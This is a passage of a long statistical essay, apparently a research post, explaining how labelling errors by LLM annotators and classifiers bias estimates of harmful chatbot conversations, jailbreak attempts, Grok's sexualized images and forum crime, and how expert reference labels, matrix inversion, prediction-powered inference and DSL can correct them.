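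Sharma and colleagues also counted conversations in which a user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief and acted on it. Their classifier, which they had tested on only a handful of examples, flagged 0.048% of conversations. They argue that if it were prone to false positives, they would have seen many spurious detections. This is a good argument that the false positive rate is low in absolute terms, since it can't be much higher than the measured rate, but a false positive rate of 0.048% would be enough to account for every detection.

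In a separate analysis of feedback from late 2024 to late 2025, moderate or severe ratings became more common, especially after May 2025. The researchers don't attribute this to any particular version of Claude. They mention that the people giving feedback may have changed, or that users may have come to trust AI more. A rise in mild cases could also have contributed, if Opus rated some of them as moderate.

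### OpenAI's figures on sensitive conversations

OpenAI published less evidence for its October 2025 figures. Besides the estimates for psychosis or mania (0.07% of weekly users) and suicidal planning or intent (0.15%), it reported possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages. The announcement gives no precision, recall or human agreement for any of these labels. The clinicians who agreed 71–77% of the time were judging ChatGPT's responses, not whether users showed signs of distress.

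OpenAI warns readers about false positives. It compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. For instance, a test that detects every patient but flags one healthy person in 1,000 would give about ten false alarms for each real case.

The estimate for psychosis or mania requires almost as much accuracy. Even if the system were right about 99.965% of the users who showed no such signs, the 0.035% it wrongly flagged would make up half of the reported 0.07% and double the rate.

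How much of this counts as error depends on the definition. OpenAI counts "possible signs" of an emergency, so an ambiguous message may belong in the figure even if the user turns out to be well. Reporting 0.07% as the share of users who are psychotic or manic means treating every ambiguous case as confirmed. OpenAI cautions that later figures may not be comparable, because its definitions, methods and users will change.

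### Rates of malicious use

The Anthropic and OpenAI figures concern harm to users. Sharma and colleagues removed conversations in which the user had malicious intent, on the grounds that Claude shouldn't empower such people. Few published rates of malicious use exist, and they tend to cover narrow or unusual populations.

*Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) starts from 14,727 real prompts about security and privacy and analyses 450 of them by hand. Of these, 31 (6.9%) were harmful or offensive requests, including nine for help with attacks on computer systems and another nine for help with attacks on individuals. People sorted the prompts, so LLM errors don't affect this step, but the 6.9% applies only to security and privacy prompts. If such prompts made up 1% of a chatbot's traffic, the harmful or offensive ones among them would be about 0.07% of the total.

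In the Chatbot Arena study, which covers all kinds of conversation, a list of typical phrases flagged jailbreaking attempts in 0.43% of user messages. The rate fell to 0.35% after Zeng and colleagues allowed for false positives. The 6,403 flagged messages contained only 2,199 different texts, so a few popular templates had a large influence on the rate. People visit the site to test models, so a jailbreaking attempt there may come from curiosity. Zeng and colleagues warn against treating their rates as typical of deployed chatbots.

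Misuse was common among the images that Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, posted in early 2026. The New York Times (2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 of these images and classed about 65% as sexualized. With so many true cases, a false positive rate of 1% would raise the estimate by less than half a percentage point.

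The definition made a much larger difference. For about the same period, The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives a total of at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women, and an estimated 3 million when men and children are included.

In the same sample, the group identified 101 sexualized images that appeared to show children, about 0.5% of the total, and estimated that Grok had produced more than 23,000 such images. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Unless someone reviewed each flagged image, a false positive rate of 0.25% on images outside this category would account for about 50 of the 101. Judging whether a generated person looks under 18 is much harder than judging whether an image is sexualized, so borderline cases affect this estimate more than the estimate for all sexualized images.

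### Why threat reports give no rate

AI companies also publish reports on the criminals and government hackers they have caught. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations from December 2025 to August 2026, including Russian espionage against Ukraine and data theft followed by extortion. The company says these are the most notable and novel cases it has found, not typical misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) is also a collection of case studies.

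These reports are valuable for learning what attackers do, but nobody can calculate a rate of misuse from them. That would require a count of all the cases in a defined population, and the companies have picked only the interesting ones. It would also require the size of that population, such as the number of conversations or users in the same months, and the share of malicious activity that investigators find. If a company doubled its number of investigators, it would probably report more cases even if attackers did nothing new.

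Misuse can still be rare when the count of it is large. In an analysis of attackers' techniques, Anthropic mentions 13,873 observations of malicious activity. If each were a separate conversation, they would make up 0.14% of ten million conversations or 0.0014% of a billion. But one operation can produce many observations. The Russian group, for example, used AI to choose targets, break into accounts, copy data and keep its access, so a count of techniques would include it several times.

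A count of zero is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models in the operations it describes, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities. Stronger safeguards may well be the reason, but we can't conclude that the newer models had a lower rate of misuse without knowing how many people used each model and how well investigators could detect misuse of each.

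### What a check of flagged items leaves out

When harm is rare, reviewers concentrate on what the annotator flagged, because a random sample of 1,000 conversations might contain only one that is harmful, while 1,000 flagged conversations could contain hundreds. Checking flagged items is a good way to estimate precision, but it provides no information about what the annotator missed.

Suppose an annotator flags 150 of 10,000 chatbot responses and reviewers confirm 135 of them. Precision is then 90%, whatever the other 9,850 responses contain.

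| Harmful responses among the 9,850 unflagged | Precision | Recall | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 93% | 1.45% |
| 100 | 90% | 57% | 2.35% |
| 200 | 90% | 40% | 3.35% |

Multiplying the measured rate by precision gives 1.35% in every row. This is the share of responses that are harmful and that the annotator caught, or recall times prevalence. It equals the prevalence if the annotator caught every harmful response, and is a lower limit otherwise.

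Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran into this limit in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* when they searched for chatbot behaviours that might contribute to psychological harm, such as claiming to have emotions or encouraging users to replace human relationships. They compared several detectors, including an LLM judge and a "cascade", in which a simple classifier picks out suspicious responses that the LLM must then confirm. On 177 responses from conversations involving delusions, they manually checked everything that any detector flagged. Precision was 88.4% for the LLM judge and 96.6% for the cascade.

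Akpinar and colleagues say these checks can't establish recall or prevalence, because nobody labelled a representative sample of all the responses. On about 10,000 WildChat responses, the reported share with at least one flag ranged from 0.4% for the LLM judge to 3.8% for one of the classifiers. Without labels for the unflagged responses, we can't tell which figure is closest to the true share.

One figure for WildChat looks like a mistake. The cascade is supposed to flag a behaviour only if the LLM judge also does, so it should never flag more responses than the judge. Yet it reportedly flagged 1.5% of WildChat responses, almost four times as many as the judge did. On the larger set of delusion conversations, the cascade flagged fewer than the judge, as expected (14.9% compared with 21.5%).

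The researchers did estimate recall on human-labelled test responses that they had generated for the study, where the cascade averaged 76% across the eight behaviours. But they had excluded requests for role-play, which real users often make. In conversations with the companion chatbot Replika, the LLM judge flagged 26.7% of responses for claiming a physical body. About 77% of the flagged responses contained narrated actions between asterisks, a common convention in role-play, compared with 25% of the others. A chatbot that says it takes your hand in a story isn't obviously claiming to have a physical body. The test set lacked this kind of grey content, so the recall and false positive rate measured there can't safely be applied to Replika.

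Zeng and colleagues checked both sides, so their study is more informative about its own errors. Their two detectors, the list of phrases and the moderation tool's labels for harassment and hate, together flagged 3.0% of user messages for possible mistreatment of the chatbot. Claude Opus 4.8 Max then judged samples of the flagged messages, and a person rechecked some of its verdicts. Precision was 82% for jailbreaking, but only 1 of 76 labels for identity-based hate was correct. Flags for such hate appeared on only about 0.01% of messages. Adjusting for precision lowered the overall rate from 3.0% to 0.90%.

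The researchers also looked at 29 messages that neither detector had flagged, and 4 of them (14%, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 31%) contained mistreatment in a broader sense. If those 29 were typical of unflagged messages, the detectors missed several times as many cases as they found, even though most of their flags were wrong. The sample is far too small to settle this, but reading 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged messages would reduce the interval's width from 25 percentage points to about 4.

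## How do labelling errors affect counts of users, movements between levels and regressions?

Researchers also use labels to count people, follow them over time and study what else they do. Errors that cancel out in an estimate of the share of posts with a given label often don't cancel out in these results.

One grey post wrongly labelled as criminal is enough to add a user to the count of those who have ever posted criminal content, so users with more grey posts are more likely to be falsely flagged. If an annotator makes this mistake on one grey post in ten, a user with one grey post and no criminal ones has a 10% chance of a false flag. If an error on one post doesn't change the chance of an error on another, a user with eight grey posts and no criminal ones has a 57% chance, because the probability that none of the eight is labelled criminal is 0.9⁸, or 43%.

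In a forum with 1,000 users of each kind and no crime, the annotator would label 10% of posts as crime but flag about 670 of the 2,000 users, or a third. The active users would seem nearly six times as likely to be criminals as the others, although they differ only in how much they write.

If one post labelled criminal is enough to count a user as criminal, missed crimes don't offset false alarms. Suppose 500 users write eight grey posts each, another 500 write eight criminal posts each, and the annotator mislabels each post independently 10% of the time, confusing grey with criminal. It mislabels about 400 posts in each direction, so the measured share of criminal posts is still about 50%, which is correct. But it almost never misses all eight posts by a criminal user, while it flags at least one post by about 285 of the 500 grey users. The measured share of criminal users is therefore about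 78%, when the true share is 50%.

Hoheisel and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to divide the users who started threads on Nulled into a general group of 30,242 and a very active group of 2,885. The general group averaged 0.90 grey opening posts per user and the active group averaged 7.59. A few prolific members pull up the active group's average. Its median user had three grey posts, which would give a 27% chance of a false flag.

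Errors at this rate couldn't explain most of the 37.5% of thread starters with at least one crime-related post. Users in the general group average 0.90 grey posts each, so at most 9% of them could get a false flag. Even if every active user also had one, the total would be about 17% of all thread starters. But a comparison between the two groups would be unreliable, because false flags are much more common among active users.

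By contrast, labelling errors can remove users from counts of those who wrote only one kind of post. If the annotator labels 70% of grey posts correctly, someone who wrote eight posts, all grey, has a 6% chance of appearing in the "only grey" group. The reported 22.8% for that group could therefore leave out many active users.

Over a longer study, users write more posts and collect more false flags, so the share who "ever" posted criminal content can rise while behaviour stays the same. A chatbot company would see the same effect if it switched from weekly to monthly figures. If a system wrongly flags one message in 100,000, a user who sends 100 messages a week has a 0.1% chance of a false flag each week. That is higher than the 0.07% of weekly users that OpenAI reported for possible psychosis or mania.

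### When the same mistake repeats

Labelling errors are probably not independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes on similar texts. If a trader posts nearly the same advertisement eight times, the model may give it the same wrong label each time.

In every column of the next table, the annotator mislabels an average of 10% of grey posts, and only the spread of those errors across users changes. In the middle column, the annotator misreads a fifth of users half the time because of how they write, and never misreads the rest. In the last column, it misreads either all of a user's grey posts or none of them.

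| Grey posts by the user | Independent errors | Errors concentrated on a fifth of users | Same label for all of a user's posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 18% | 10% |
| 8 | 57% | 20% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 20% | 10% |

Repeated errors lead to fewer false flags on users, but each one looks more convincing. In the last column, one user in ten has eight crime labels out of eight and seems to be a committed criminal. Requiring at least two crime labels would reduce the chance of a false flag from 57% to 19% if errors were independent, but it would still flag these users.

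Some official records contain errors that repeat. *Measuring temporary employment* (Pavlopoulos and Vermunt, 2015) compared a Dutch labour survey with an administrative register of employment contracts. An error in the register tended to recur in the next period, while a correct entry was almost never followed by an error.

To find out how much repeated errors on the same user's posts matter on a forum, researchers could check several posts by each of a few hundred users. They can't tell whether errors cluster by user from a test on 100 posts by 100 different people. It would also help to read the posts of users who have exactly one crime label, since a single mistake would change whether they count as criminal.

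### Moves that never happened

Hoheisel and colleagues also used a Markov chain to study how users moved between benign, grey and crime-related posts. The chain gives the probability of each possible next label based only on the current one. It includes a start state for when the user joins and an end state for when the user stops opening threads.

The researchers calculated a separate chain for each group. General users most often began with a benign post (42%) and active users with a grey one (43%). In both groups, fewer than a third began with a crime-related post. Users tended to stay at the same level, and active users followed a grey post with another grey post 60% of the time. When users moved, it was usually to an adjacent level. The researchers conclude that disclosure develops gradually and that people who escalate tend to do so one level at a time.

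Labelling errors can create false moves between levels. Suppose a user writes only grey posts, which the annotator labels grey 70% of the time, benign 15% and crime 15%. This user appears to be outside the grey level on 30% of posts. The post after each error will probably be labelled grey, so the user also appears to return.

Counting pairs of consecutive posts makes the problem look worse. The two posts get different labels in 46.5% of pairs, which looks like a move between levels. The apparent move is between adjacent levels in 42% of pairs and between benign and crime in only 4.5%. About nine in ten of these false moves are therefore the small steps that a theory of gradual escalation predicts.

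### The American who was unemployed last week

Economists have known about false moves for decades. Poterba and Summers (1986), in *Reporting Errors and Labor Market Dynamics*, studied the monthly survey that measures US unemployment. The survey classifies people as employed, unemployed or out of the labour force, and the middle category, unemployed, is the hardest to classify. Interviewers contacted some households again about a week later and repeated the questions about the original week. A person's status in a past week cannot change, so every difference between the two interviews came from an error.

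| Apparent move | From one month to the next | Same week, asked twice |
|---|---|---|
| Employed to unemployed | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Unemployed to employed | 25.5% | 9.7% |
| Unemployed to out of the labour force | 20.9% | 16.1% |
| Out of the labour force to unemployed | 2.7% | 2.3% |

Poterba and Summers point out that survey errors which largely cancel out in the unemployment rate can still badly distort counts of changes in employment status, because anyone the survey misclassifies in only one of two months seems to have changed status. They estimate that the usual figures could understate how long unemployment lasts by as much as 80%. Some of the monthly rates of change were hardly higher than the rates of pure error.

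Later studies found similar distortions. In the Dutch data, 5.7% of temporary workers in the survey and 8.5% in the register appeared to get a permanent contract within three months. After correcting for errors in both sources, Pavlopoulos and Vermunt put the rate at 3.2%. The register's errors tended to repeat, but a run of errors still creates a false move when it starts and another when it ends. Varriale (2025) cites a German study in which errors accounted for almost half of the observed moves out of poverty.

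### A forum where nobody changes

Labelling errors could produce much of the pattern on Nulled even if no active user ever changed level. Suppose each active user writes only one kind of post, and that 10% of their combined posts are truly benign, 68% grey and 22% criminal. The annotator labels grey posts as above, mislabels 5% of benign posts and 10% of criminal posts as grey, and labels all other benign and criminal posts correctly.

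The labels would then be about 20% benign, 50% grey and 30% crime, almost exactly the mix that GPT-4.1 assigned in the active group. After a post labelled grey, the next one would be labelled grey 67% of the time. Active users wrote about 15 opening posts each, so roughly one post in 15 was a user's last and had no next post. Allowing for that lowers the figure to 62%, close to the 60% that Hoheisel and colleagues report. Moves from benign to grey would be five times as common as moves from benign to crime.

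These error rates are invented. They imply an accuracy of 77% on the active group's posts, which is lower than the 83% from the test on 100 posts but within that test's margin of error. The example shows that, without better information about the errors, we can't use the reported chain to rule out the possibility that Nulled's users never changed, though it doesn't prove that they never did.

Errors affect each of the study's findings differently:

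- **Staying at one level.** Independent errors weaken this pattern, because they break up runs of identical labels. If active users chose a level at random for every post, another grey post would follow a grey one only about 47% of the time, so the reported 60% suggests real differences between users. Repeating errors could produce false persistence, though, for instance if the model labels the same harmless advertisement crime every time.
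- **Moving one level at a time.** Errors could easily produce this, especially since GPT-4.1's mistakes were usually one level off. The size of the grey class also contributes. Grey labels are more common than crime labels, so a benign post is more likely to come before a grey one than before a criminal one even if the order is random.
- **Rarely starting with crime.** This needs a comparison with later posts. Crime-related posts make up about 24% of the general group's opening posts and 29% of the active group's, so a starting share below a third is no evidence of caution.

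The first posts give weak evidence of real change. In the active group, 43% of users started with a grey post, while 49% of all the group's posts were grey. Labelling errors unrelated to the order of posts would affect first and later posts equally, so they would not explain the difference. But the most prolific users have more influence on the 49% figure, and they may have preferred grey topics from the beginning.

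### Telling real moves from false ones

Without collecting new labels, researchers could first shuffle the order of each user's labels and recalculate the chain. If small steps are just as common in the shuffled data, their frequency is no evidence of gradual escalation. Researchers could also compare the first and second halves of each user's posts. Real escalation would put more criminal content in the second half, while labelling errors would be spread over both.

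Shuffling can't distinguish labelling errors from users' real movements back and forth between levels. To tell them apart, people would have to read pairs of consecutive posts, some with an apparent move and some without, and label them without seeing the model's labels or the order of the posts. If they confirmed only a third of the moves, the other two-thirds would probably be errors.

Running GPT-4.1 twice on the same posts is a much weaker test than the American reinterview, because the model repeats most of its mistakes. If a user writes "cracked" in one account advertisement and not in the next, the model might label the two advertisements differently and repeat those labels on every run. The user would then appear to move between levels in every run.

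Statisticians can also use a hidden Markov model, which treats the true level as unknown and estimates movements between levels and labelling errors together. Pavlopoulos and Vermunt used one for their correction. *Prognosis of high‐risk human papillomavirus‐related cervical lesions* applies the method to ordered grades of disease and allows for errors between adjacent grades, which is close to the problem on Nulled. But a model that assumes independent errors would treat a repeated error as the user's true level. The Dutch study had two sources of data and allowed for repeated errors in one of them, whereas the Nulled study has only one set of labels for the whole forum.

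### Who sends private messages?

Regressions estimate how an outcome varies with several factors at once. Hoheisel and colleagues used one to study whether users who started threads had also sent a private message. Of these users, 46% had. The results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and an odds ratio of 1 means no association.

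| Type of opening post | Odds ratio for sending a private message | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grey | 3.68 | 3.50–3.86 |
| Crime-related | 2.64 | 2.50–2.79 |
| Benign | 1.42 | 1.35–1.49 |
| Unclear | 0.96 | 0.86–1.08 |

The paper describes users who write more grey posts as 3.68 times more likely to have sent a message, but this overstates the result. The figure is an odds ratio for a one-unit increase in log(posts + 1). If the logarithm is natural, going from no grey posts to one multiplies the odds by about 2.5. That would raise a user's probability from the average of 46% to about 68%, which is roughly 1.5 times as high.

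When an annotator confuses grey and criminal posts, the estimated effect of each label mixes the effects of both kinds of post. As a simplified example, suppose each grey post raises the chance of sending a message by 10 percentage points and each criminal post raises it by 2. If a fifth of the posts under each label belong under the other, and this mix is the same for all users, a post labelled grey will appear to add 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2, or 8.4 points, and a post labelled criminal will appear to add 3.6. The gap shrinks from 8 points to 4.8. If GPT-4.1's errors were like this, the real difference between the effects of grey and criminal posts would be larger than the reported one.

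However, the codebook may have created much of the difference. It classes account trading as grey, and traders have an obvious reason to use private messages. One of the study's published examples of a grey post advertises game accounts and asks people to "Contact me via PM". Under the Hack Forums codebook, which counts selling accounts as crime, the order of the two odds ratios might well reverse. The regression would give the same result whether grey posts indicated hidden crime, as Hoheisel and colleagues suggest, or only trading.

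The comment summaries in the prompt could also make a harmless post look like a deal, for example if they include replies such as "sent you a PM". The model would then make more errors on posts by people who use private messages, so its errors would be related to the outcome.

In a related analysis, Hoheisel and colleagues assigned each user to the level of most of their posts and examined who exchanged messages with whom. Mostly grey users accounted for 50% of the contacts of mostly benign users, 51% of those of mostly criminal users and 63% of those of other mostly grey users. They take this as evidence of the grey group's central role. But that group contains 46% of the users in the analysis, so the first two figures are only slightly above what its size would predict. The 63% is well above it, which suggests that mostly grey users prefer contact with each other. Random errors would probably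 weaken such a preference by putting some users in the wrong group.

### How random errors can exaggerate an effect

Many researchers assume that random errors make real effects look smaller. This is usually true on average when a factor has two levels, such as criminal and not criminal, and the error rates are the same whether or not the outcome occurs (epidemiologists call such errors "nondifferential").

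The assumption fails with three or more levels. Dosemeci, Wacholder and Lubin (1990), in *Does nondifferential misclassification of exposure always bias a true effect*, gave examples in which such errors exaggerated the effect of a middle level or reversed its direction. The errors could even reverse the overall trend across the levels.

Suppose, for example, that there are 1,000 benign, 1,000 grey and 1,000 criminal users, of whom 20%, 30% and 60%, respectively, send private messages. The annotator labels every benign user correctly but labels 20% of grey users as criminal and 20% of criminal users as grey. Both error rates are the same for users who send private messages and users who don't.

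| Class | True share who send messages | True odds ratio | Measured share | Measured odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 20% | 1.00 | 20% | 1.00 |
| Grey | 30% | 1.71 | 36% | 2.25 |
| Crime | 60% | 6.00 | 54% | 4.70 |

The measured grey class contains 800 truly grey users, of whom 240 send messages, and 200 truly criminal users, of whom 120 do, so 360 of its 1,000 users send messages. The errors move the grey odds ratio away from 1 and the crime odds ratio towards it. *Information bias*, a chapter from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, describes the same combination, in which the estimated risk is too high in the middle category and too low in the highest.

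Labelling errors can also reverse the difference between grey and benign users. If only 15% of grey users sent messages, a smaller share than among benign users, the measured share would be 24%, and grey users would seem more likely than benign ones to send messages.

Comparing the two confused classes directly is safer. The true odds of sending a message are 3.5 times as high for criminal users as for grey ones, but the measured ratio is 2.1, so the errors shrink the difference. *Non-differential measurement error does not always bias diagnostic likelihood ratios* (Fosgate, 2006) gives this as a general result for errors between two levels, unless wrong labels outnumber right ones. In comparisons with the lowest level, the errors could shrink or enlarge the difference.

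*When will nondifferential misclassification of an exposure preserve the direction* (1994) shows that such misclassification can't reverse the trend if the outcome rises or falls steadily with the true level and the average measured level rises with the true one. Most reasonable annotators would meet the second condition. The first is doubtful on Nulled, where private messaging seems to be most strongly associated with the middle level.

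All these results require error rates that don't depend on the outcome. According to *How far from non-differential does exposure or disease misclassification have to be*, rates that are only approximately equal across outcomes don't guarantee that an effect will look smaller, even with two levels. Errors in the factor and the outcome can also be linked, for instance because both come from the same questionnaire (Cooper, Powers and colleagues, 2026, *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects*). The Nulled study avoided this problem because the forum's database recorded who sent messages, but a study that used one LLM to label both the public posts and the private messages would have it.

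Cooper and colleagues also describe a study of silica dust and lupus in which better measurement reversed the result. Standard job codes gave a relative risk of 0.4, as if the dust protected workers, while detailed job histories gave 2.9.

### When the outcome has the wrong labels

In the Nulled analysis, the labels were possible predictors of private messages. Labels are often the outcome, however, as when researchers ask whether new members post more criminal content than old ones. *Benchmark Illusion* includes a simulation of the second case.

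The simulation has 10,000 patients, about half of whom receive a new antibiotic. An annotator reads their records and marks whether each had a bad reaction. The drug's true effect is a log odds ratio of 1.0, which means it multiplies the odds of a reaction by about 2.7.

| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect (true value 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of all labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
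| Misses 25% of reactions with the new drug and 1% without it | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of reactions with the new drug and 30% without it | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator gives a result closer to the truth than the second annotator, whose labels make the drug look much safer than it is. The third is about as accurate as the second, but its labels exaggerate the danger. In a forum study, a model that didn't know the slang of experienced members would miss more of their crimes, making newcomers seem worse by comparison.

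The random errors also reduce the estimate considerably, because they shrink the difference between the groups to 70% of its real size.

*Benchmark Illusion* then repeats two published analyses with labels from eight LLMs. The first analysis is of a trial of a reading programme with 5,494 young pupils in 30 American schools. The programme's effect on writing was 0.44 when humans graded the pupils' social studies essays. When the models graded them, the effect was always positive but ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. Gemma-3-27B produced the largest of these effects, although its grades had a lower correlation with the human ones (0.65) than the best model's did (0.73).

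The second analysis concerns economic news on Russian state television. The original study, which used crowd workers, found that reports mentioned Russian officials more often in connection with good news than with bad. Two of OpenAI's open models reproduced this result, but Qwen-2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B produced the opposite one, even though Gemma's results were the closest to the human ones in the first analysis. The human labels may be wrong in either analysis, so the comparison doesn't prove which models were wrong, but models that produce opposite results from the same reports can't all be right.

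The most useful accuracy test for the Nulled regression would compare error rates between users who sent private messages and users who didn't. A hundred test posts are too few for that, because with 50 posts from each group and an error rate of about 17%, the two measured rates could differ by nearly 15 percentage points by chance. A larger set of expert labels would show whether the errors depend on messaging, and researchers could also use it to correct the odds ratios.

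## Can the estimates be corrected when the grey class has no agreed true label?

Expert labels on a sample of posts can correct a measured rate, as long as the experts are right. Most published corrections assume this, and they are easiest to understand when it is true.

### Working backwards from the errors

With two classes, anyone who knows the recall and the false positive rate can rearrange the equation for the measured rate to find the prevalence:

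prevalence = (measured rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. On the forum that is 35% benign, 35% grey and 30% crime, the annotator labelled 32.25% of posts as crime. Its recall was 90%, and it labelled 525 of the 7,000 other posts as crime, a false positive rate of 7.5%. The formula gives (32.25 − 7.5) / (90 − 7.5), or 30%, which is the true share.

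The same numbers would give a wrong estimate on a forum with a different mix of posts. If 50% of posts were grey and 15% were crime, the annotator would label 21% as crime, and the formula would correct that to 16.4% instead of 15%. The estimate would be too high because the larger grey share raises the false positive rate to 8.8%.

Keeping the three classes separate avoids this problem. Since (*B*, *G*, *C*) = (*b*, *g*, *c*) × *M*, multiplying the measured shares by the inverse of the confusion matrix *M* recovers the true ones. For this annotator, the inverse gives:

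*c* = 0.013 × *B* − 0.247 × *G* + 1.139 × *C*

The measured shares of 38.5%, 29.25% and 32.25% then give a crime share of 30%, and the matching formulas for *b* and *g* give 35% each. A large measured grey share lowers the crime estimate because it implies many grey posts, some of which the annotator labelled as crime. For the other forum, with measured shares of 40.75%, 38.25% and 21%, the same formula correctly gives 15%.

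This works only if the annotator treats each class the same way on both forums. Similarly, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), researchers can use one set of reference labels to correct an LLM's verdicts on several chatbots only if they assume that its error rates are the same for each chatbot.

### The cost of a small reference set

In practice, researchers have to estimate the matrix. Suppose experts label 100 random posts and find 35 benign, 35 grey and 30 crime-related. The annotator labels about five of the 35 grey posts as crime, and one more or fewer would change that error rate by almost 3 percentage points.

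The rate at which grey posts get the crime label has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of √(0.15 × 0.85 / 35), or 6 percentage points. Grey posts make up 35% of the forum, so this alone gives the crime share a standard error of about 2 points (0.35 × 6). Inverting the matrix magnifies the uncertainty, and the other error rates are uncertain too, so the overall standard error of the crime share is 3.7 points, or a 95% margin of about 7 points either way.

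The correction is meant to remove an error of 2.25 points, but with 100 reference posts it would usually leave the estimate further from the truth than the uncorrected figure. Researchers can't know this in advance, because the same annotator with a different leaning on grey posts could be off by 5.75 points. Reducing the margin of error to 2 points would take about 1,300 reference posts.

Choosing a better mix of posts would reduce the standard error slightly, to 3.1 points with 54 grey posts, 40 crime posts and 6 benign ones. Lee and colleagues propose adjusting the mix during labelling for this reason, but researchers would have to read many other posts to find 54 that are truly grey.

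*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the two-class correction to an AI judge that decided whether pairs of items from different reviews of the same paper were similar. The judge recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly labelled 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs as similar. To show the uncertainty, the study recalculates the correction 10,000 times, randomly varying the error rates and the selection of papers. This is good practice because three mistakes in 94 are compatible with a false positive rate from 1% to 9%. If such a judge called 5% of pairs similar, the true share could be zero or about 4.5%.

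The study also applies these error rates to pairs of human reviews, although its reference set contained no such pairs. It describes the assumption that the rates carry over as plausible but untested.

### When grey posts get the same labels as their neighbours

The two-class correction divides by recall minus the false positive rate. If an annotator flags 50% of harmful posts and 40% of harmless ones, the divisor is 0.1, so a 1-point error in the measured rate becomes a 10-point error in the estimate.

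With three classes, inversion can fail in a less obvious way. Suppose the annotator labels benign and crime posts as before, but labels grey posts benign 47.5% of the time, grey 7.5% and crime 45%, which is halfway between its figures for benign and crime posts. A forum containing only grey posts would produce the same measured shares as one that was half benign and half crime. The matrix then has no inverse, and no calculation from those shares can distinguish the two forums.

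The correction also becomes useless when the matrix is close to having no inverse. If an annotator labelled grey posts benign 40% of the time, grey 20% and criminal 40%, the matrix would have an inverse, but with 100 reference posts the estimated share of criminal posts would have a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

According to *Unconfused ultraconservative multiclass algorithms* (2015), a confusion matrix always has an inverse if each class gets its correct label more often than all the wrong labels combined. This is a useful quick check, but passing it doesn't guarantee a precise estimate from a small reference set.

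When misuse is rare, a small error in the estimated false positive rate can also make the corrected prevalence negative. In the chatbot example, the measured rate was 0.29% and the false positive rate was 0.20%. A team that checked 1,000 harmless conversations might easily find three false flags instead of two and estimate the false positive rate at 0.30%, which is higher than the measured rate.

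*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an LLM judge that flagged nothing in one batch of conversations with a transaction agent, although the judge was known to miss about four in five problem patterns. The paper concludes that a rate near zero gives no information about true prevalence. This goes slightly too far. If recall were 20%, zero flags in 1,000 items would put prevalence below about 1.5%. But a judge that misses most problems may miss some kinds completely, and then zero flags would put no limit on how common those kinds are. The paper also warns that its recall figure is for problem patterns, while the correction formula needs recall for individual turns. A chatbot company would make the same mistake if it measured recall on whole conversations and used it to correct a share of messages.

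### Adding the average difference

Another approach doesn't need a confusion matrix. Experts label a random sample of the posts, and researchers use the average difference between the experts' labels and the LLM's to adjust the LLM's total:

estimated share = LLM's share over all posts + average of (expert label − LLM label) over the sample

Each label is 1 for crime and 0 for anything else. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, extended this idea to many other statistics and gave it its current name, or PPI for short. They note that for a simple average, PPI is the "difference estimator" that survey statisticians already used.

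On the forum with 10,000 posts, the LLM labelled 32.25% as crime. Suppose experts label a random 500 and find that the LLM wrongly labelled 26 as crime and missed 15 crime posts. Correcting for these errors changes the estimate by (15 − 26) / 500, or −2.2 points, to about 30%, with a 95% margin of error of 2.5 points. The experts' labels alone would give a margin of 4 points, and the experts would have to label nearly 1,300 posts to reduce it to 2.5.

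The random sample must come from the same posts as the total, so labels from one forum can't correct the rate on another. But the LLM's errors can depend on the topic, the writer or anything else, because the sample contains them in roughly the right proportions.

This method is also more precise than working backwards from error rates. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove this for two classes and large samples in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. In the example, 100 expert labels would give a margin of 5.6 points, compared with 7 for the inverted matrix.

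If the LLM is very inaccurate, using its labels can make the estimate worse than one based on the experts' labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ therefore multiplies the LLM's contribution by a number that depends on how well its labels predict the experts'. Multiplying by 1 keeps the full contribution, and multiplying by 0 removes it.

### Choosing which posts the experts read

A random sample wastes much of the experts' time on posts like the Photoshop question. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) presents design-based supervised learning (DSL), a method that lets researchers oversample difficult posts, provided that they know each post's chance of selection and that no post has a chance of zero.

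DSL starts with a predicted label for every post, which can come from the LLM or from a model trained on the LLM's labels and other information. For each post that an expert reads, it adds a correction:

adjusted label = predicted label + (expert label − predicted label) / chance of selection

Suppose a post had a 5% chance of being selected for expert labelling, the LLM predicted 0, and the expert labelled it as criminal. Its adjusted label is 0 + 1/0.05, or 20, because it represents about 20 posts with similar mistakes. If the LLM predicted 1 and the expert labelled the post 0, the adjusted label is 1 − 1/0.05, or −19. Such values make no sense for a single post, but the average of the adjusted labels is right, and researchers can also use them as the outcome in a regression.

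Egami and colleagues tested DSL's estimates of shares in 17 datasets, using an older LLM and 100 expert labels. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in percentage points for four of the datasets.

| Task | LLM accuracy | LLM labels only | Expert labels only | DSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 78% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Emotion | 70% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
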